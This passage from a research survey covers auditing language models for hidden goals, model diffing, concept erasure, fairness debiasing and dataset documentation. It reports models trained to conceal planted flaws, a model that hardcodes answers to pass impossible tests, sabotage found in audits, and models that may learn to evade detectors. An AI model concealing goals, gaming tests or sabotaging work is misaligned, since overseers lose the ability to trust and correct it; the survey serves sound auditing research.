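| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer. None of these techniques helped when the auditor had to write the prompts, but they helped a great deal when a second model generated a varied set of prompts and returned all the results.

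User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, worked especially well on the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The auditor rarely discovered this behaviour through plain chat. With user sampling, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and so found both the group and the unequal treatment without anyone naming them. The auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

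The 58.0% average combines very different success rates. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded 86.6% or 82.6% of the time on models trained with documents, depending on the training against confession. The average therefore implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained with demonstrations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may just reproduce them when it completes text. Developers who do not know that a model has a wrong goal will not have trained it on descriptions of that goal, so the lower figure seems a better guide to their situation.

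### Why tools that read the internals did worse

Five of the tools read or altered the model's internal activations. On models trained with documents and given the weaker protection against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Even at their best, they did worse than the varied prompts.

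Sparse autoencoders, which had worked well in the SHIFT experiment, gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 audits with plain chat, in eight after a sparse autoencoder had shown active features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with varied prefilling.

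Part of the problem was how the auditor used its tools. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty hindered the auditor, because steered models often produced false confessions that it wasted time investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable auditor might make better use of the same information, so these results do not show that the information was missing.

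The scoring is also lenient because it does not penalize the auditor for the nine other guesses, whereas someone auditing a real model would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a flaw appeared during a known stage of training, an auditor can compare the model before and after that stage and examine only what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 hidden-behaviour models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

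δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training)

where hⱼ is the vector of activations at token j in a middle layer. They then translated δⱼ into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had acquired a love of cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers. On text unrelated to cats, its δⱼ translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI auditor with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

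This success depends partly on the training data having a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated data, most of the trace disappeared. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each possible next token, again on unrelated text. This method can separate two subjects when the training covered both.

An implanted assumption about gender was harder to find. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to assume that its user was female. They used one method based on a language model and another based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods found that the altered model gave shorter, less detailed answers, a side effect of the training, but neither detected the assumption. Both did find undocumented differences between a preview and a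 stable release of Google's Gemini.

An auditor may not have an earlier version with the same architecture. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method for comparing unrelated models. It uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which some features are shared by both models and others are reserved for each. When the researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. With that feature suppressed, Qwen would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The method found the feature in all five repetitions, but it also produces thousands of other candidates, few of which matter. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind the tool, presents it as a first step that auditors must follow with other tests.

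All these methods need a model without the flaw for comparison. Comparing two CoinRun agents that both learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin would not reveal the flaw, because both have it. If a trained agent were compared with an untrained network, all of its skill at the game would show up as a difference along with the flaw.

### Audits of commercial models

AI companies now use similar agents on their own models. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an agent found seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4, the same agent also found behaviours that nobody had implanted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations could drift into.

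Anthropic also tested its pre-release audit on three models that commit sabotage. The automated agent exposed only one on its own. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour. Automation narrowed down what to read, but a person still had to recognise what was wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) instead starts from a named concern, sabotage. It places Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that give them an incentive for sabotage, and finds misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs. Many cases came from "overeagerness", meaning the model took a role or task too far. This kind of search can measure how often a model commits sabotage, but it is less likely to uncover a goal unrelated to sabotage.

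These audits show that agents can find unplanned behaviour in commercial models, but not what share of it they find, because no one has a full list of that behaviour. Researchers can calculate a success rate only for flaws they planted, so the rate's usefulness depends on how closely those flaws resemble natural ones.

### Whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws that arise unintentionally. The training that implants them is usually short and focused on one subject, which leaves the traces that Minder and colleagues detected. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely. Each of their 14 behaviours can also be described in one line, which may not be true of a misgeneralized goal.

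On the other hand, all the AuditBench models were specially trained to conceal their flaws, whereas a model with a natural flaw may not conceal it. The CoinRun agent doesn't, and anyone who moves the coin will see the agent run past it. Implanting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to study. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. One of these models gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision, because its training had rewarded only the one-word answer.

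Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models by a gentler method that kept the hidden rules but preserved more of the models' general ability. They then looked for the rules with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The logit lens improved most where retraining had restored the most ability. They found a similar pattern in 19 models with other planted quirks, where the lens's success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.76.

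To make planted flaws more realistic, they recommend blending the altered model with the original:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here W₀ and W₁ are the parameters of the original and altered models, and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the flaw. Wang and colleagues used this approach to build medical models with three demographic biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Again, an AI auditor's success at uncovering the bias varied with how much of the original model's ability and style remained.

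The AuditBench results suggest that how a flaw is planted affects an audit's success at least as much as which flaw it is. The easiest and hardest types of model had the same 14 behaviours, but the average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. No single figure from such tests can therefore predict how often an audit would find a flaw that arose naturally.

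All 56 models also learned their behaviour from examples or descriptions of it, whereas a misgeneralized goal comes from training data in which two goals lead to the same behaviour. A closer test would be to train language models on such data, as Langosco and colleagues did with game-playing agents in CoinRun, and then ask auditors who had not seen the data to identify the goal each model had learned.

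## Removing an unwanted variable from a model

Once an auditor finds a variable that a model should not use, developers can try to stop the model from using it. Fairness researchers have trained models against a second model trained to predict the variable, edited models' activations to remove it, and given more weight in training to the groups on which a model performs worst. Some of these methods passed their own tests but left most of the unwanted information in place.

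### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains two networks together. The predictor learns a task, such as estimating who has a high income, while the adversary learns to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, adjust the predictor's weights at each step using

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

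L_P and L_A are the losses (errors) of the predictor and the adversary, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the predictor's weights that raises a loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so the first term improves the predictions. The second term removes the part of that change that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that better predictions do not also help the adversary. The third term increases the adversary's loss, and α controls how strongly.

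Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (1, 2), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the middle term, the result would be (0.5, 2), and training would lower both weights, even though lowering the first helps the adversary. With the middle term, the result is (−0.5, 2), so the first weight rises and the second falls.

An adversary that sees only the prediction pushes the model towards demographic parity, and one that also sees the true outcome pushes it towards equalized odds. On census data, the method met equalized odds to within 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the criterion holds exactly if the best possible adversary gains nothing from the prediction, but in practice developers know only that their own adversary has failed, and a better one might succeed.

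Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to detect a variable shows that the variable has been removed. They trained networks on Twitter messages for two tasks, judging sentiment and detecting whether a message mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from each network's internal representation. In the test on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterward on the same representations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages that neither network had seen.

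| Task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy after ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. The network probably only had to fool an adversary that was still learning, while the new classifier was trained on a fixed representation. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the amount of information that remained but did not eliminate it.

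Developers who train a language model against a detector of bad behaviour run a similar risk, since the model may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving well.

### When removal defeats the measurement

A similar problem had gone unnoticed in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along a "gender direction":

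bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Bolukbasi and colleagues then set this quantity to zero for every word that is not inherently about gender, so by their measure the bias was gone. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used a standard algorithm to sort the 1,000 words that had been most biased into two clusters. The clusters still matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words correctly predicted the bias of 88.9% of another 4,000.

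The correction had moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words but left it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a hiring model could still learn to treat such words alike. According to Gonen and Goldberg, the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness measures are particularly prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. A probe for an unwanted concept likewise loses its value once developers have trained a model to defeat it. They then need a test they did not use in the removal, such as Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier or, better, distinguishing inputs.

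### Erasing a concept from activations

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. An early method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process until new classifiers can't predict the concept. This can also delete a lot of other information. In one test on BERT, an older language model from Google, twenty rounds of trying to erase parts of speech (such as noun and verb) removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

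Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do it in one step, which removed only 17 dimensions in the same test. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier gains nothing from the activations, by any standard (convex) measure of loss, exactly when every class has the same average activations. To erase gender, for example, it is enough to make the averages for men and women equal. The smallest edit that does this is

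r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a vector of activations and μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from x.

Other kinds of classifier can still detect the concept when the averages are equal. If half of the men have the value −1 on some feature, half have +1, and all the women have 0, both averages are 0, but squaring the value separates the two groups perfectly.

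Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on BERT's representations of short biographies. The average gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

### Erasing a cue that is associated with the task

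LEACE equalises averages over everyone, but the refitted classifier's gap compares men and women in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) makes that gap less surprising. It proves that if the cue and the task are associated, linear erasure over the whole population must leave a linear trace of the cue among cases with the same correct answer, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task.

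Their main example is detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, and classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut, much as the skin-lesion classifier used rulers. In a set of 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose a score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without. In general, the two averages differ by

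(π₁ − π₀) × d

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of collapsed lungs with and without a tube, and d is the difference in average score between the two diagnoses. LEACE forces the averages to be equal. Either d becomes zero, which makes the score useless, or the score has to treat patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on the tube.

The experiment confirmed this. In the table below, 0.5 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The last column shows results for He and colleagues' own variant of LEACE, which equalises averages only among images with the same diagnosis.

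| | Original | LEACE | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting the tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made treated cases harder for the linear classifier to detect than untreated ones, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still often tell who had a tube. A standard check would not have revealed this, because a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. The variant kept more of the useful signal without making the tube much easier to detect. The difference between classifiers was larger on photographs of faces. After LEACE, linear classifiers recovered the erased attributes with scores of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

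The variant needs examples of every combination of cue and task, and only 170 of the hospital's images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. If every image with a tube had shown a collapsed lung, and every image with a collapsed lung had shown a tube, the two labels would have marked the same images, and erasing one would have erased the other. Cue and task coincided in this way in the biographies that Marks and colleagues used to train their SHIFT classifier, and in the original CoinRun levels. SHIFT avoided the problem because people could recognise gender in features learned from more varied text.

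### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks also took their directions from other data. After finding that instructions against discrimination failed in realistic hiring prompts, they edited four open models' activations while the models were reading résumés. They located race and gender using a separate set of invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer of the model, their method has four steps:

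1. Average the activations for each group, which gives r₊ and r₋ (for example, for White and Black candidates).
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation σ, and scale the result to length 1. The division, a simple form of whitening, stops a few highly variable components from dominating the direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
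4. Move every new activation vector v to the midpoint, v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

They do this for both race and gender, at every token. If the two groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 4.5 and one at 1.8 would both move to 3, so they would no longer differ along that direction. Deleting the direction would instead move both to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally processes. In early tests, deletion worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

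After the edit, interview rates typically differed between groups by less than 1 percentage point, and always by less than 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions had been derived from names and other explicit signals. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B, from 73.2% to 69.5%). In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

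This is stronger evidence than the early results on word embeddings, because Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, not just the direction they had edited. They did not try to remove every association with gender, so an edited model may still link nursing with women. They also applied the edit while the model was running, so there was no later training in which the model could learn to work around it, as the refitted profession classifier did.

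*MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE when the activations are standardised. A method for removing gender from a classifier can therefore also remove other concepts from a language model, with the same limitations.

### Whether a goal can be erased

Race was a convenient variable to erase because a model does not need it to judge a résumé. Belrose and colleagues erased information that language models do need, parts of speech, from every layer of several models. They then measured how well the models predicted text, in bits of error per byte. For Pythia-12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a method would score if it ignored context and used only the frequency of each token. Erasing random directions instead raised the error only to 0.63.

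The CoinRun agent poses the same difficulty. Its unintended goal involves the right-hand end of the level, or perhaps the wall there, and it needs to perceive walls to move around. Erasing its representation of walls might stop it from running to the end, but mostly by making it incompetent. An assistant that seeks approval must represent what people believe, but an honest assistant must do so too in order to explain something clearly. In both cases, the developers want to change how the system uses a concept, but erasure removes the concept from every use.

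Removing one concept can also damage related ones. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that erasing one object or style from an image generator with a simple formula noticeably degraded others, especially those the model represented similarly to the erased one.

Erasing a variable also doesn't give the model the intended goal. If the weather reporter that predicts its evaluator's verdict could no longer represent the evaluator, it would not necessarily start to report its own best guess. It would need further training, and training on the same data might teach it to predict the verdict again in a different way.

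Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the unwanted directions during training, so the model has to learn the task without them. The researchers aimed it at emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Because the purpose is to influence what the model learns, developers could in principle restore the concept afterwards for its legitimate uses. But somebody must recognise the unwanted concept before training. Another risk, which Belrose and colleagues raised about any attempt to build erasure into training, is that the network might learn to encode the erased concept in a form that no linear method can detect.

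Another option is to list what a model may use instead of what it may not. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They added an artificial bonus for men to the scores that their models learned to predict. After names, pronouns and other signs of gender were removed from the applications, a model given a random woman's and a random man's could still tell which was which 81% of the time. When the representation was made uncorrelated with gender, the models were still moderately biased and selected weaker students.

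The researchers then worked with admissions staff to define 396 relevant measures, such as grades and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Models trained only on these scores showed almost no bias when the researchers changed the signs of an applicant's gender. These models also selected students with higher true scores than models using the other remedies did.

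This approach does not require examples where the cue and the task call for different outputs, so it is attractive for dealing with misgeneralized goals. But it requires a task narrow enough for experts to list everything relevant. Isley and colleagues found that when the artificial bonus went to applicants with certain degrees, the quality of the selected class still fell, because the list included those degrees. A general-purpose agent's list would have to contain almost every concept it might need, including those that could form part of a wrong goal.

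### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training leaves the model's concepts alone and changes which errors matter most. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. The method that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, instead chooses the model θ that solves

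min_θ max_g E[loss of θ on group g]

One of their tests uses the bird photographs described earlier. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 on the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 0.01 on the other 4,739 images, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.1. The first model has the lower average loss (0.03 against 0.10), which ordinary training minimizes, but the second has the lower worst-group loss (0.3 against 2), which group DRO minimizes.

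This advantage can disappear in a large network that fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early, or strongly penalise large weights, before the method worked well on all their datasets. The figures below are accuracies for the worst group on new data:

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
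|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With ordinary training instead of group DRO, stopping early lowered the worst group's accuracy to 6.7% on the birds and 25.0% on the faces.

Group DRO requires somebody to suspect the cue and label every training example by group. Training on minimax regret relaxes this requirement by having an adversary search for the situations in which an agent does worst. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the regret of a policy π on a level θ as

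G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own result. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. An adversary that looked for low rewards might instead choose impossible levels, from which the agent would learn nothing. On an impossible level, regret is zero.

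Abdel Sadek and colleagues run their test in a maze where a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse might learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. They prove that if training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it may accept one that makes this mistake. Under minimax regret, the adversary can put the cheese elsewhere in every level, so the same mistake can lower the average reward by up to 1. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best expected reward when deployed, whatever mixture of the possible levels it meets. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level and that the adversary can choose any level.

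Adversaries used in practice are less thorough. In the corner maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method succeeded when only 1% did. The most advanced method stored difficult levels, edited them to make similar ones, and received exact calculations of regret. It succeeded at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. When the share was zero, it succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

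Without the exact calculations, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a third environment, where the agent collected keys to open chests. It estimated the best possible result on each level from the agent's best result there so far. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimates were unreliable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning also stalls once the agent's worst-case regret can fall no further, because the adversary keeps returning to levels where no improvement is possible, even if the agent could still improve on others. With their revised method, the agent continues to learn.

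Minimax regret comes closest of these remedies to addressing goal misgeneralization, because developers don't have to name the unintended goal. A more capable adversary should also be better at finding rare failures, but it can search only situations that developers can simulate. For example, a simulator for the restaurant-booking assistant would need to be able to generate a pandemic.

The method also needs a reward that remains correct in the situations it finds, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. The weather reporter's developers do not have such a reward. On overcast days that their evaluator mistakes for sunny ones, the honest agent would have high regret and the evaluation simulator would have none. The adversary would therefore select those days, and training on them would teach the agent to stop being honest.

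## Dataset documentation and predicting goals from training data

Developers need a model before they can erase a concept from it or audit it. Dataset documentation starts while people are still collecting the training data, so a reader can notice a problem before a model learns it. Evaluation awareness is no obstacle, because no model is being tested. But to predict a misgeneralized goal, the reader would have to notice that two goals fit the data equally well and then work out which one the model will learn.

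### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that describe their behaviour, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar documents for training data. Each datasheet asks the dataset's creators questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

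*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a similar record for collections of text and speech. A data statement explains why the curators chose the texts and which language variety the texts are in. It also describes the speakers and the annotators (the people who labelled the data), including their age, gender and native language.

A model card describes the trained model instead. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) propose one or two pages on the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people, including combinations of groups. They cite a real case that resembles Kearns and colleagues' invented lender. A lawsuit over discrimination against Black women at General Motors failed in 1976, although the company hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men as factory workers.

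Documentation can prevent harm because creators who read a datasheet's questions before collecting data may change their plans, and users who read the answers may see that the data do not suit their purpose. For example, a datasheet should give the share of each subpopulation that the dataset identifies, so a developer could see that a set of faces contains few dark-skinned women before training a classifier on it.

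A misleading association in training data is harder to see than a gap. Bender and Friedman cite a system that judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews and rated Mexican restaurants too low because "Mexican" was associated with negative words in its training text. A data statement would have named the source of that text, but probably not the association. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, that creators cannot foresee every use, and that finding a bias often requires demographic labels the creators do not have.

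### Whether people write and read the records

In 2021, Karen Boyd tested the effect on readers by giving 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asking them to think aloud while they worked with it. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the study was small and provides little evidence about problems that an engineer would not recognise as problems.

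Many records are incomplete. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two language technology conferences in which 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in their own section. The final version of the questionnaire spreads these questions through the other sections.

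*TEDI* (2025) presents 143 questions that a reader can answer from a dataset's documentation, and applies them to more than 100 datasets that combine media such as text and images. Many popular datasets fell short of minimum ethical standards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards moderately affected how often people downloaded the models. This suggests that people notice the cards, but not that they use the models differently.

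### What AI companies disclose

Outsiders know least about the training data of the largest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, one of the topics companies disclosed least about.

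Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says that the new edition made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

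The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may omit information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve if they state and justify the gaps.

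The EU's AI Office can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which also notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data. *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*, a guide by the law firm Revera, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anyone who modifies a model must publish a further summary that covers only the new data and refers to the original model.

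*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) explains that the summaries required by the rule should help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection. That is a different purpose from predicting behaviour. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on their books needs a list of sources, while someone trying to predict a goal needs to know which features of the data always occurred together.

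Access to a model's weights does not make up for missing documentation of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

### Datasheets for the earlier examples

If the designers of the original CoinRun levels had filled in a datasheet, they would have said that the levels were for training agents to collect a coin, and described the enemies and obstacles. One datasheet question is whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set. The designers would have answered no if they had thought about levels with the coin elsewhere, but otherwise they could have answered every question honestly without mentioning where the coin was.

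A template in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) might have worked better, because it is for listing a dataset's requirements. "The coin can be anywhere the player can reach" is a natural requirement for a coin-collecting task, and the original levels would not have met it. But the template would have helped only if someone had written that requirement.

The restaurant-booking assistant is a more hopeful case. A datasheet includes the dates of data collection. An entry such as "2017 to 2019" would not have worried anyone in 2019, but in the spring of 2020 a reader could have seen that the data predated the pandemic and asked what the assistant would do now. A record can therefore help people spot a constant that nobody noticed at the time, if someone rereads it when the world changes.

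Documentation would be most useful for the weather reporter. A datasheet should state whether people observed each label directly or inferred it from something else, and how they checked it. The developers would have to write that they inferred sunshine from temperature and rainfall and had no measurements to check against. A reader could then ask when warm, dry days are not sunny, and so find the inputs that distinguish reporting the weather from predicting the evaluator. The reader would still not know which of the two the system had learned to do.

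### Which of two goals an agent learns

Brown and Young studied that last step in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. In the simplest version, each maze contained only the goal object, so the training data did not distinguish the goal of reaching red objects from the goal of reaching crosses. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times with each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

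For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess player's rating, and fitted the scores to the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that an agent's preferences mostly form a single ranking. The scores come from watching the trained agent, so this result does not predict preferences from the training data.

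Agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour, which fits a known tendency of the type of network Brown and Young used. But the influence of each feature varied. An agent trained on red crosses went mostly for crosses, while one trained on red diamonds went mostly for red objects.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

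### Predicting preferences from training history

To predict these preferences without watching the agent, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them:

1. **Value each object.** An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ marks its colour and shape. The matrix S describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
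2. **Convert values into choices.** With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / [exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1]. The 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. **Simulate the training stages in order.** Each stage changes w so that the agent becomes more likely to reach that stage's goal. The next stage starts from the result.

If there is no other object in the maze and training runs to completion, the change in a stage is approximately

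w_new = w + [(c − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

where φ and v are the features and current value of the goal, and c is the value at which training stops. The change is large if the agent does not yet value the goal, and small if earlier training has already made the goal attractive.

The method has 57 adjustable parameters, including the entries of S. Brown and Young fitted them to the preferences of 298 agents. With those parameters, one can calculate how an agent would choose between a blue cross and a red ring, ignoring runs in which it reaches neither:

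| Training history | Blue cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 87% | 13% |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 60% | 40% |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 35% | 65% |
| Red diamonds only | 23% | 77% |

The agents in the two middle rows trained on the same mazes, so a list of the training data's contents would be the same for both, yet one should prefer the cross and the other the red object. Training on red diamonds first makes the agent value redness, so it already values a red cross fairly highly. The second stage then moves w only about half as far as it would in an untrained agent, so the agent learns less about crosses.

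The order of training stages does not usually matter this much. The full method correctly predicted 87.71% of clear preferences, compared with 87.10% for a version that ignored the order and 77.28% for a version that knew only the last stage. A record that left out earlier training would therefore lose much more predictive accuracy than one that listed the stages in the wrong order.

Brown and Young measured these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the parameters, but when they held out a quarter of the training histories, the method's error rose by only about 1%. The method also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance when fitted only to one-stage agents. Its accuracy fell to 79.03% when they ignored runs in which the agent reached neither object, probably because this brought in more pairs where the agent seldom reached either.

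Documentation could supply some of the information the method needs. Wan and colleagues' index already has indicators for whether a company discloses every training stage and the objective of each. The EU's linked summaries for modified models could in principle also help a reader reconstruct the sequence of stages.

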